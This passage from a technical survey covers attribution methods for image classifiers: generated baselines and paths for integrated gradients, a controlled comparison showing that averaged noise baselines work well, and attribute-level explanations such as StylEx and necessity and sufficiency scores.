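With a VGG classifier, SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the exhaustive search of Goyal and colleagues. Its regions were also more likely to contain parts that distinguish the two species, with a precision of 0.84 against 0.76 when the target class was random and 0.64 against 0.56 when it was a plausible mistake. These scores depend on lists of each species' colours and shapes, so they measure how well the regions match what is known about the birds.

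The same reservation applies to a teaching experiment in which people learned to tell two similar warblers apart. After studying ten pairs of photographs, those who saw SCOUT's regions classified 95% of new birds correctly, compared with 60% for random regions and 77% for whole photographs. The regions evidently helped people learn about warblers, but SCOUT never edits an image, so it doesn't check whether editing these regions would change the classifier's decision. A user could add that check by swapping the features of the two highlighted regions, as Goyal and colleagues do, and running the rest of the network.

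## Generated baselines and paths for integrated gradients

Paired IG can use a counterfactual image as its baseline, but it still interpolates linearly between the two images, so the halfway image shows both superimposed. Since 2024, several research groups have also used generative models to choose the path, expecting more realistic intermediate images to produce less erratic gradients and therefore a cleaner attribution map. Some of their methods also start from noise instead of a black image. In a controlled test of such methods in 2026, most of the improvement came from the new baseline and very little from the path.

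### How the path divides the credit

IG's general path formula works for any route from the baseline to the input. A program approximates its integral with a series of images $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$. For each pixel $i$, it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's change in the next step, then adds up the products to get the credit $A_i$:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{(k+1)} - x_i^{(k)}\big)$$

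In the earlier example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), whichever feature moves first gets no credit, because its gradient is 0 until the other one moves. A path can even overshoot, for example by raising $x_2$ to 3, then raising $x_1$, then lowering $x_2$ to 2:

| Path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
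| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ overshoots to 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

On a graph with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the credit of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the credit of $x_2$ is the remaining area of the 1 × 2 rectangle. The total credit is the same for every path because it depends only on the endpoints.

A curved path can also give credit to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. Between (1, 0) and (1, 2), the straight line gives $x_1$ no credit. But if the path first lowers $x_1$ to 0, then raises $x_2$ to 2, and finally returns $x_1$ to 1, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that paths from generative models can do this, whereas a path on which every pixel moves steadily from its baseline value to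 its input value can't. This could help with black pixels that matter, but the credit then depends on which path the generator takes.

The choice of path matters only when features interact. If a classifier's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, every path gives the same credits, because each feature's credit is the change in its own term. Image classifiers combine pixels in complicated ways, so the path can matter a lot for them.

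### Paths that need no generator

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) adapts the path to avoid steep, irregular parts of the classifier's output, where IG picks up much of its noise. At each step, the method moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10%, towards their values in the input. The other features move later, when their gradients may be smaller. The resulting maps are much less noisy, but the intermediate images are not realistic, since a pixel that has reached its final colour may be next to one that is still black.

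Other methods change the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the difference between the baseline and the image into patterns and adds the largest ones first, so the broad layout appears before the fine detail. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses gradients to construct both a counterfactual baseline and the path to it. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from the image and changes it until the classifier spreads its probability as evenly as possible over all the classes. This defines "no information" by the classifier's output, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour. The paper also describes Geodesic IG, which looks for the shortest path, using the classifier's gradients to define distance.

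These methods need only the classifier, so they take less compute and avoid the risk that a poor generator distorts the map. However, all except Kim and Lee's use the classifier's gradients both to choose the path and to divide the credit. Guided IG deliberately delays changing pixels with steep gradients, some of which may be steep because the classifier relies on those pixels. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by choosing the path without using the classifier. Methods based on autoencoders can do the same.

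### Paths through an autoencoder

In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) try to make IG's maps less noisy and harder to manipulate. In a targeted attack, someone alters an image imperceptibly so that its map resembles that of a different image, while the classifier's output barely changes. Zaher and colleagues argue that both problems become less severe when the path follows the data manifold.

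Their method, Manifold IG, trains a VAE and encodes the baseline and the input as codes. It then looks for the shortest path between the codes, measuring length by how much the decoded image changes. A straight line through pixel space is like a tunnel between two cities, and the method looks for the shortest route over the surface instead. If $z(t)$ is a path of codes and $J$ is the matrix of directions in which the decoded image moves as each number in the code changes, the program minimises

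$$E = \frac12\int_0^1 \big\|J(z(t))\,z'(t)\big\|^2\,dt$$

The program decodes the codes along this solution, called a geodesic, and applies the path formula to the resulting images. Zaher and colleagues report maps that people find more intuitive and that are substantially harder to manipulate. But they trained their classifiers on images that the VAE had reconstructed, so the classifiers had learned from the kind of image that appears on the path. A user who wants to explain an existing classifier won't have that advantage.

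Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, combine an autoencoder with the selection rule from Guided IG. They begin with a geometric argument against Guided IG. A small step along the curved surface of realistic images leaves the tangent space only by an amount proportional to the square of the step. If the tightest bend has a radius of 1, a step of 0.01 can rise at most 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 above the tangent space. Guided IG changes some pixels but not their neighbours, and realistic images rarely vary in this way. If its step makes an angle of 45° with the tangent space, it ends about 0.007 from that space, roughly 140 times as far as the surface could bend. These errors can build up over many steps.

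Their method, MA-GIG, makes the selection among the numbers of the code:

1. Encode the baseline and the input.
2. Starting from the baseline's code, decode the current code and compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to each number in it.
3. Move the numbers with the smallest absolute gradients, such as the lowest 5%, part of the way towards the input's code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.
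5. Decode all the codes, and put the real baseline and the real input at the two ends of the series.
6. For every pixel, multiply each gradient by the pixel's next change and add up the products.

Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, in a way the decoder has learned from real images. Step 5 gives the path the right endpoints but also creates a jump at each end. The final jump covers everything the VAE did not reproduce, plus any distance the code still had to move. The path also begins at a black image, so its early part can't look much like a photograph.

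Kim, Lim and colleagues used VAEs that other groups had already trained as parts of large image generators. They scored each map by DiffID, its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. These are the results for a ResNet-18 classifier:

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Straight line between codes | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
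| Manifold IG | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| Guided IG | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 |
| MA-GIG | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 |

With two other classifiers included, the tests covered nine combinations of classifier and dataset. MA-GIG beat Guided IG in all nine and scored highest of all the methods in eight. A straight line between codes scored below ordinary IG in all nine, and Manifold IG did so in eight. So decoding the path through a VAE didn't improve these scores by itself. Scores improved only when the program also chose which numbers to change, and on ImageNet the same selection rule achieved most of the gain without a VAE.

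The combination still did better than either part alone, possibly because the images were more realistic. Another possible explanation is that moving many pixels together smooths the map, whether or not the images are realistic. Applying the selection rule to simple image patterns, such as those Kim and Lee use, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Kim, Lim and colleagues compared the intermediate images of MA-GIG and Guided IG, using a network that estimates how different two images look to a person. Averaged over 100 photographs, MA-GIG's images stayed closer to the input throughout the path. As they acknowledge, this isn't a direct measure of realism. A path that quickly jumps close to the input and stays there would also score well.

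The choice of VAE made a moderate difference. The VAE from a generator called Kandinsky reconstructed images most accurately but gave the lowest DiffID on ImageNet, 0.233, compared with 0.264 for the best VAE. Kim, Lim and colleagues conclude that a good match between the VAE's training data and the images being explained matters too, not just accurate reconstruction. They also report that MA-GIG has lower insertion scores on ImageNet than both Grad-CAM and methods that search directly for a good mask.

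### Paths from diffusion models

Lei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Denoising Diffusion Path* that earlier methods tried to avoid the noise but overlooked that intermediate images often diverge from the training data, which makes the noise worse. Their method, DDPath, therefore takes its intermediate images from a diffusion model that the classifier's gradient steers towards the class.

Kavak and Wachinger found two faults in the algorithm published by Lei, Li and colleagues. The denoising process is not guaranteed to end at the image being explained, and the algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the changes in the pixels. For $f(x) = x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of ½, the credit should be ½, but the algorithm returns 1, whatever images lie on the path. It therefore lacks completeness and behaves more like SmoothGrad than like IG. Lei, Li and colleagues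 have released no official code, so their program may differ from the published algorithm.

*Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) trains a diffusion model to generate paths instead of images. The training paths come from a stick-breaking process, which randomly breaks a stick of length 1 for each feature into one piece per step of the path. The length of each piece determines how far the feature moves in that step, so some features reach their final values earlier than others. The method, DiffIG, generates several such paths in the latent space of a VAE and averages the resulting attribution maps.

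Averaging over random schedules is sensible in its own right. In the example of $x_1x_2$, averaging over the two orders gives each feature a credit of 1, so neither gets extra credit for its place in the order. Shapley values are averages over orders for the same reason.

DiffIG adds guidance to this averaging, so the user can steer the diffusion model towards paths with desirable properties, such as a high predicted score for faithfulness. It reportedly achieves a DiffID of 0.637 on photographs of pets and 0.430 on a smaller version of ImageNet, and matches or outperforms earlier path methods.

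Kavak and Wachinger object that the network behind this guidance learned to predict the gap between insertion and deletion, which is the same quantity that DiffID measures. They also point out that in DiffIG's own experiments, the method kept 96 to 99% of its best DiffID with the guidance switched off. Choosing the single path that the guidance rated highest did much worse than averaging many paths. The improvement therefore seems to come from averaging, which doesn't require a diffusion model. On a different measure of faithfulness, DiffIG scored −0.0025 on the pets, which is effectively zero, though Guided IG did no better.

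### Paths from transport flows

Zhang and colleagues separate two decisions that most methods make together: how to divide the credit along a given path, and which path to take. For the first, they prove that the path formula is the only possible rule under a short list of reasonable conditions. For the second, they use optimal transport, the theory of moving one collection of points onto another while minimizing a chosen quantity. Here they move random noise onto real images and minimize the average squared speed of the points.

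No one can compute this optimum exactly for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a flow model. They pair a noise image $z_0$ with a real image $z_1$, blend the two, and train a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta\big((1-t)z_0 + t z_1,\, t\big) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\|^2$$

To explain an image, the program follows these directions backwards until it reaches a noise image, which becomes the baseline. It then follows them forwards, stores the images along the way, replaces the last one with the original, and applies the path formula. The sum of the credits differs from the correct total by 19% with 10 steps, 5% with 50 steps, and about 1% with 200 steps.

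A second round of training, called Reflow, straightens the paths by training on pairs produced by the first flow. Zhang and colleagues trained each version three times with different random seeds, and the rank correlation between the resulting maps rose from 0.66 without Reflow to 0.88 with it. This is a large improvement, but the learned flow introduced the problem. IG with a black baseline trains no flow, so it gives the same map every time.

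On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the average deletion score (lower is better) was 0.456 for the transport flow, 0.444 for a path from a diffusion model and 0.670 for ordinary IG. On faces, the scores were 0.184, 0.175 and 0.188, respectively. The scores varied far more from image to image than between methods, so Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive.

The intermediate images on a flow's path are not claimed to be realistic. They fall somewhere between noise and photographs, whereas autoencoders are meant to produce a clean image at every step.

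### Why exact transport gives straight lines

Optimal transport first pairs each noise image with a photograph. In a one-dimensional example, the noise values are 0 and 1 and the data values are 10 and 12. Pairing 0 with 10 and 1 with 12 gives a total squared distance of 10² + 11² = 221. The other pairing gives 12² + 9² = 225, so the first is better.

Next, each pair needs a path. Any path from $x_0$ to $x_1$ is a straight line plus a detour $\xi(t)$ that starts and ends at zero:

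$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + \xi(t)$$

Its average squared speed is

$$\int_0^1 \|\gamma'(t)\|^2\,dt = \|x_1 - x_0\|^2 + \int_0^1 \|\xi'(t)\|^2\,dt$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it is zero because the detour ends where it began. The last term can't be negative, so every detour increases the objective, and the path that minimizes it is a straight line at constant speed. Along that line, the path formula is ordinary IG.

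Zhang and colleagues state that if the transport were exact, their method would be IG with a carefully chosen noise image as its baseline. Their learned paths are close to this ideal, since they were only 2.3% longer than straight lines on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on faces. They found no systematic advantage for the curved path from their first-round flow over a straight line between the same two endpoints. The line had slightly better deletion scores, and the curve had slightly better insertion scores.

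Kavak and Wachinger add that low transport cost has no established connection with faithfulness. For example, the cost depends partly on the speed of movement along the path, but this speed does not affect the credits.

### Separating the baseline from the path

The equation with the detour also describes every other path method, and Kavak and Wachinger used it to design a controlled test. Changing the baseline changes the total to be explained, $f(x) - f(x')$, while the detour only affects how that total is divided among the pixels. A method that replaces a black baseline with a flow from noise changes both the baseline and the detour, so comparing it with ordinary IG can't show which change helped.

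The baseline itself involves two choices. A flow traces each photograph back to its own noise image, so the method changes the kind of baseline, from black to noise, and also matches a particular noise image to each photograph. Kavak and Wachinger tested the path, the matching and the need for a generator one at a time:

- **The path:** they kept the noise image that the flow had found and replaced the curved path with a straight line.
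- **The matching:** they shuffled the noise images among the photographs and again used straight lines.
- **The generator:** they replaced the whole procedure with a straight line from freshly drawn random noise.
- **The use of extra computing:** they compared 16 straight lines from 16 random noise images with 16 stick-breaking paths from a single one.

The random noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is the brightest value. The program clips the values outside this range, about a third of the total, and the resulting baseline looks like harsh coloured static. Kavak and Wachinger call the average over several such baselines Expected Gaussian IG.

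It is a variant of Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the training data:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\text{IG}_i(x; x')\big]$$

Suppose the function is $x_1x_2$, the input is (1, 2), and the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely. IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of 1 and 1 with the first baseline and 0 and 2 with the second, which Expected Gradients averages to 0.5 and 1.5. These credits add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baselines. Expected Gradients needs a set of real images, whereas Expected Gaussian IG needs only a random number generator.

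The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. Two classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (PVT-v2-B2), were each tested on all three datasets, making six combinations. Two large models generated the paths, a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. They were chosen because PixelDiT's paths are straighter than the diffusion model's.

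Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods on nine measures. Five measure faithfulness, including the deletion and insertion scores. Another of the five hides a random 5% of the pixel values 100 times and checks whether the output falls further when the hidden values have higher total credit. Three measures check whether the highest-scoring pixels lie on the object, using outlines or boxes available for the pets and ImageNet. The last compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class chosen at random, and high similarity means the method largely ignores the class.

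### What the controlled test found

These are the average deletion scores for each stage of the comparison, where lower is better:

| Baseline and path | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph's own noise image, learned path | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Photograph's own noise image, straight line | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Another photograph's noise image, straight line | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Fresh random noise, straight line | 0.127 | 0.127 |

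IG with a black baseline scored 0.264, where lower is better. A straight path from the noise image that PixelDiT found lowered the score to 0.137, and curving the path lowered it by less than 0.001 more. With the diffusion model, curving the path made the score worse. On this measure, nearly all the improvement over ordinary IG came from the baseline.

Kavak and Wachinger also tested the differences for statistical significance, with 48 tests per comparison, one for each combination of measure, dataset and classifier. For the diffusion model, the straight line was better in 33 tests and the learned path in 3. For PixelDiT, the straight line was better in 10, the learned path was better in 13, and 25 showed no clear difference. Kavak and Wachinger stress that 35 of the 48 PixelDiT tests either favoured the straight line or found no difference, but 38 either favoured the learned path or found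 no difference. These results suggest that PixelDiT's curved path changed the results without making them better or worse overall.

The advantages were also systematic. PixelDiT's path won all six tests of monotonicity correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher credit have larger effects on the output, while the straight line won all six tests of class sensitivity. A user who cares mainly about one of these properties could reasonably prefer the path that scores better on it.

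Matching each noise image to its own photograph didn't help. Shuffling the noise images among the photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator. Over all the measures, shuffled noise was better in 33 of 96 tests and matched noise in 7. One possible reason is that the recovered noise keeps a faint trace of its photograph, which would reduce the difference between baseline and input where the object is.

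A single draw of random noise did better than PixelDiT's full procedure in 23 tests and worse in 5. It did better than the diffusion model in 40 tests and worse in none. PixelDiT took 200 passes through the generator to produce each path, and random noise took none.

Averaging made the largest further difference. These are the averages over all the combinations:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) |
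|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.61 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.61 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.48 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.61 |
| Random noise, 1 line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.53 |
| Random noise, 16 stick-breaking paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.55 |
| Random noise, 16 lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.40 |

The average over 16 noise baselines ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. It beat the 16 stick-breaking paths in 40 of 48 tests and lost only one, so using extra computation for more baselines worked better than using it for more paths. But it needs about 16 times as many gradients as a single line or a single generated path, so it is fairer to compare the two generators with the single line.

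Static was the best baseline in this test, although it was one of the least realistic. It had better deletion scores than Expected Gradients, which starts from real photographs. This may be partly because static has no edges or objects of its own, while a cross-fade between two photographs contains both.

The linear case helps explain the benefit of random noise. If a linear classifier has weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$, a noise baseline $z$ gives that pixel credit $w_i(x_i - z_i)$. Averaged over many draws, this becomes $w_ix_i$, because the noise has a mean of 0, which is mid-grey. A plain mid-grey baseline gives the same result, so black pixels get credit but mid-grey pixels get none. Real networks aren't linear, and for them the method also averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does. The test doesn't show how much of the gain requires noise, because a plain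 grey baseline was not among the 15 methods.

The deletion and insertion tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey. This probably favours baselines centred on grey over black ones, and it may exaggerate the weakness of ordinary IG. It matters less when comparing random noise with generated paths, because both start from noise. Deletion and insertion scores also depend on the classifier's output for unrealistic images. The measures that use outlines give high scores to any method that finds objects, and guided backpropagation did well on them even though it produced almost the same map for every class.

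### Where autoencoder paths stand

Kavak and Wachinger didn't test Manifold IG or MA-GIG, and their main criticism applies less well to MA-GIG. Its path starts at the given baseline and ends at the input, as in ordinary IG, so its higher scores can't come from a new baseline. They are evidence that the choice of path can matter. The autoencoder is also the only one of these generators meant to give the classifier a clean image at every step, which was the original reason for using a generative model. Testing paths that run through static can't show whether this works.

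But ordinary IG and Guided IG are weak methods to compare against. In Kavak and Wachinger's test, Guided IG had a worse deletion score (0.227) than a single line from random noise (0.127). Kim, Lim and colleagues included neither random noise nor Expected Gradients in their main comparison, and their scores can't be compared with Kavak and Wachinger's because the classifiers and test settings differ. Until someone tests MA-GIG against averaged noise baselines on the same images, the averaged baselines are the better default for users who want an ordinary IG map, because they need no generator and the evidence for them is stronger.

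However, random noise can't replace a counterfactual image. IG from noise is used to explain why the classifier scores a retina higher than noise, while IG from a healthy version of the same retina is used to explain what separates the diseased eye from the healthy one. Kavak and Wachinger accept that generative models may still be valuable for counterfactual explanations. These can be tested in the same way, by keeping the generated healthy retina as the baseline and comparing the generated path with a straight line between the same two images.

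## Scoring attributes such as colour or shape instead of pixels

A heatmap gives each pixel one number, but the same pixel can contribute to an object's colour, size and texture. Suppose an image has a grey disc of 100 pixels on black, each with a brightness of 0.5. Classifier A adds up the brightness of every pixel. Classifier B counts the pixels brighter than about 0.1 and halves the total, so it responds to the disc's size but ignores its exact shade. Both output 50. IG with a black baseline assigns 0.5 to each pixel of the disc for both classifiers, so the two heatmaps are identical.

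Changing one property of the disc at a time shows how the classifiers differ. If the disc's brightness increases to 0.6, A's output rises to 60 and B's stays at 50. If the disc grows to 120 pixels, both outputs rise to 60. A few lines of code can redraw a disc, but changing only the size of a cat's pupils in a photograph requires a generative model.

### Training a generator with the classifier

StylEx, the method of *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), finds such changes without a list of attributes. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that builds each image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing a single coordinate often changes a single visible property. An ordinary StyleGAN2 has no reason to reproduce the details that matter to a particular classifier, so StylEx trains a new one with the classifier in the loop:

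1. An encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a code.
2. The program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code and converts the result into style coordinates.
3. The generator makes an image $x'$ from the coordinates.
4. The program adjusts the encoder and the generator to reduce the loss

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

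Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises unrealistic images, $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the generator's response to its code smooth, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between $x'$ and $x$. The last term grows when the classifier's probabilities for the two images differ.

The program then searches for coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class, using images that the classifier puts in other classes. It moves every coordinate of every image up and down, and keeps the change with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images for which that change alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It ignores any coordinate that raises the score whether it is moved up or down.

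The user sees each attribute as a pair of images, before and after the change, with the classifier's probability for each. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top attributes included eye shape, an open or closed mouth, and pointed or dropped ears. To explain one image, the program can also add changes one by one until the classifier's decision changes.

### Whether people recognise the attributes

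*Explaining in Style* tested whether people could recognise the attributes and whether changing them altered the classifier's decision. Participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two others showed the same one, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other test, the program changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images. The last column repeats that test with an ordinary StyleGAN2:

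| Classifier | Participants correct | Decisions flipped | Flipped, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 93% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 92% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Wild cat species | – | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Macular edema | – | 100% | 0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference for retinas, because the ordinary generator had produced only healthy-looking ones and so had no coordinate that could show the disease. It made almost no difference for faces. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely flipped the classifier's decision, and it took 40 to flip it for 94% of the images.

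Other participants described attributes in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, they all wrote "glasses". For each StylEx attribute but one, the descriptions had a word in common.

An attribute that people recognise can still be irrelevant to the classifier. An earlier way of choosing coordinates, by Wu and colleagues, gave leaf attributes that participants recognised 91% of the time, but changing them flipped only 14.6% of decisions. The 100% for retinas also deserves some caution, because the loss rewards the generator for any pattern that produces the right output, even one too faint to see, and participants did not judge the retinas. However, the top retinal attributes did match known signs of the disease.

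StylEx has been hard to reproduce. *[Re] Explaining in Style* reports reimplementing the method because the training code was missing. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in another paper with the same title, attributed the difficulty to long training times and gaps in the published details.

### Eyeliner and pale eyelids

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks with photographs of the retina and outer eye and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers interpreted the image pairs. Some attributes were signs that doctors already knew, such as the spokes of a cataract or wider retinal veins in smokers.

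Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned a confounder. In a different task, paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, possibly because diabetes affects the glands there. Eyeliner and pale skin both appear along the edge of the eyelid, so a heatmap would probably look much the same for both.

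The image pairs show what affects the classifier, but the panel's explanations of why are hypotheses. For example, a thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is common in old age, lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. This was surprising because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel noticed that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. Lang and colleagues also found attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

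StyleGAN works best on standardised pictures like these and poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary widely, as they do in photographs of skin conditions.

### Scores for named descriptors

StylEx leaves people to name each attribute. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, automate this for datasets with labels such as "lipstick" or "glasses". They make a counterfactual image $x'$ by latent search, train a predictor $g_a$ for each descriptor $a$, and score the change:

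$$\phi_a(x,x') = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{diam}(\mathcal{Y}_a)}$$

The denominator is the range of values the descriptor can take, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label. If the predicted probability of lipstick rises from 0.1 to 0.8, lipstick scores 0.7.

Averaging these scores over many images requires some care, because some counterfactuals raise the classifier's output and others lower it. Suppose one face becomes "young" and its lipstick score is 0.7, while another stops being "young" and its lipstick score is −0.6. The plain average is 0.05, which hides a consistent pattern. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore reverse the sign for images that start in the positive class:

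$$\psi_a = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\phi_a(x_i,x'_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is −1 for an image that starts in the positive class and 1 for any other image. The average is now (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, so lipstick is associated with youth in both cases.

The MNIST experiments produced counterfactual images without descriptor scores. The classifier had mistaken one 6 for a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left so that the classifier recognised the digit as a 6. To turn a 4 into a 9, the search curled and extended the 4's left prong.

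On CelebA, they trained a StyleGAN3, found a latent code for each of 10,000 faces, and, for each descriptor, fitted a logistic regression to the codes. They averaged the scores over 100 counterfactuals for each classifier. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows raised the scores for youth, attractiveness and femininity. Bushy eyebrows and lower cheekbones were also associated with youth, a slender nose with attractiveness, and facial hair with masculinity.

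These scores describe how the image changed, but a user wants to know which changes affected the classifier. The classifier's output does not appear in the formula for $\phi_a$, so if a counterfactual adds lipstick and removes glasses, lipstick can get a high score even when the classifier responds only to the glasses. Changing one descriptor at a time and rerunning the classifier would show which changes affect its output.

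The method can also score only the attributes that the analyst has labels for. One counterfactual for the gender classifier removed the person's hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so that change could not be scored directly. "Wavy hair" was the nearest substitute and ranked among the top descriptors. Goldwasser and Hooker also left out the labels for smiling and blur to concentrate on concrete facial features, so their scores could not show whether the youth classifier relied on blur.

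### Necessity and sufficiency

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define scores that do depend on the classifier's decision. Write $a$ and $\hat a$ for the presence and absence of an attribute $A$, and $y$ and $\hat y$ for a positive and a negative decision. The subscript $A \leftarrow a$ refers to the decision after an edit sets the attribute to $a$:

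$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A\leftarrow a} \mid \hat a, \hat y)$$

An attribute's necessity is the share of positive cases with the attribute that turn negative when an edit removes it. Its sufficiency is the share of negative cases without the attribute that turn positive when an edit adds it.

Suppose a classifier predicts macular edema for 60 photographs that contain exudates. When a generator removes the exudates, the prediction changes to "healthy" for 15 of them, so the necessity is 15/60 = 0.25. The classifier also predicts "healthy" for 40 other photographs, which have no exudates. When the generator adds exudates, the prediction changes to "diseased" for 36 of them, so the sufficiency is 36/40 = 0.9. Exudates are nearly always enough for a "diseased" prediction, but most of the 60 photographs also contain other evidence that is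 enough, perhaps the bright fovea. A single importance score would not distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

Alipour and colleagues train a small network to edit faces. It takes a face's latent code and the desired attributes, and outputs a new code. The loss penalises wrong attributes and large changes to the code. They can use a generator trained on a different dataset without retraining it.

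One experiment tested six attributes on an attractiveness classifier, using 200 generated faces. Adding heavy makeup or youth was most likely to turn "unattractive" into "attractive", and adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse. The experiment also scored a logistic regression with known weights, and the scores broadly agreed with the signs of those weights. The exact values are rough because there were so few faces, and a score based on 50 of them can have a standard error of about 0.07.

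A more serious problem is that the edits change several attributes at once. Alipour and colleagues assume that the six attributes are independent, though two of them, maleness and having a moustache, are related. They acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the effects well. The score for a moustache may therefore include the effect of a more masculine face.

### Attributes that depend on one another

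Some of these accompanying changes are correct. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) argue in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* that editing an attribute should also change its effects but not its causes. For example, ageing a face should also turn the hair grey, but changing only the hair colour to grey should not add wrinkles.

One method for scoring attributes needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to those it affects. For each attribute, a small network learns to predict the attribute's likely values from those of its causes. To test an attribute, the program sets its value, draws new values for every attribute it affects, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then finds or generates images with these values and averages the classifier's outputs for them.

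The test images show a coloured object in a room, and their brightness is roughly the average of the floor and wall hues, both numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier outputs the floor hue plus twice the brightness. Raising the floor hue by 0.2 raises the brightness by 0.1, so the output rises by 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If an edit holds the brightness fixed, the output rises by only 0.2. The 0.4 is right for someone who wants to know what repainting the floor would do, but the 0.2 is better for a developer who wants to know how strongly the classifier responds to the floor hue itself.

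Parafita and Vitrià used the method to explain an error by a real classifier. They tried every value of each attribute, with 100 samples for each value, and found that only changing the floor hue could correct the error. The hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and a value between 0.6 and 0.9 would have given the right answer.

The experiment with shapes and colours didn't need a generator, because the dataset contained every combination of them. For faces, the researchers found no existing generator that was good enough. GANs learn to avoid rare combinations, so a GAN used to add a moustache to a woman may fail or make the rest of her face more masculine. Generators have improved since 2019, but someone still has to supply the graph, and a missing arrow changes the scores.

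### Directions without the classifier's gradients

StylEx trains its generator using the classifier's gradients, which a user doesn't have if the classifier is available only through an online service. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, need only its outputs. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which stores an image as a short code for its main content and a noise image for fine detail. The method has five steps:

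1. Encode one source image, and make many small random changes to its code $z$.
2. Decode each altered code, run the classifier on the image, and measure how different the image looks from the original.
3. Train a small substitute network to predict the classifier's score, $p_f(z)$, and the visual difference, $p_s(z)$, from the code.
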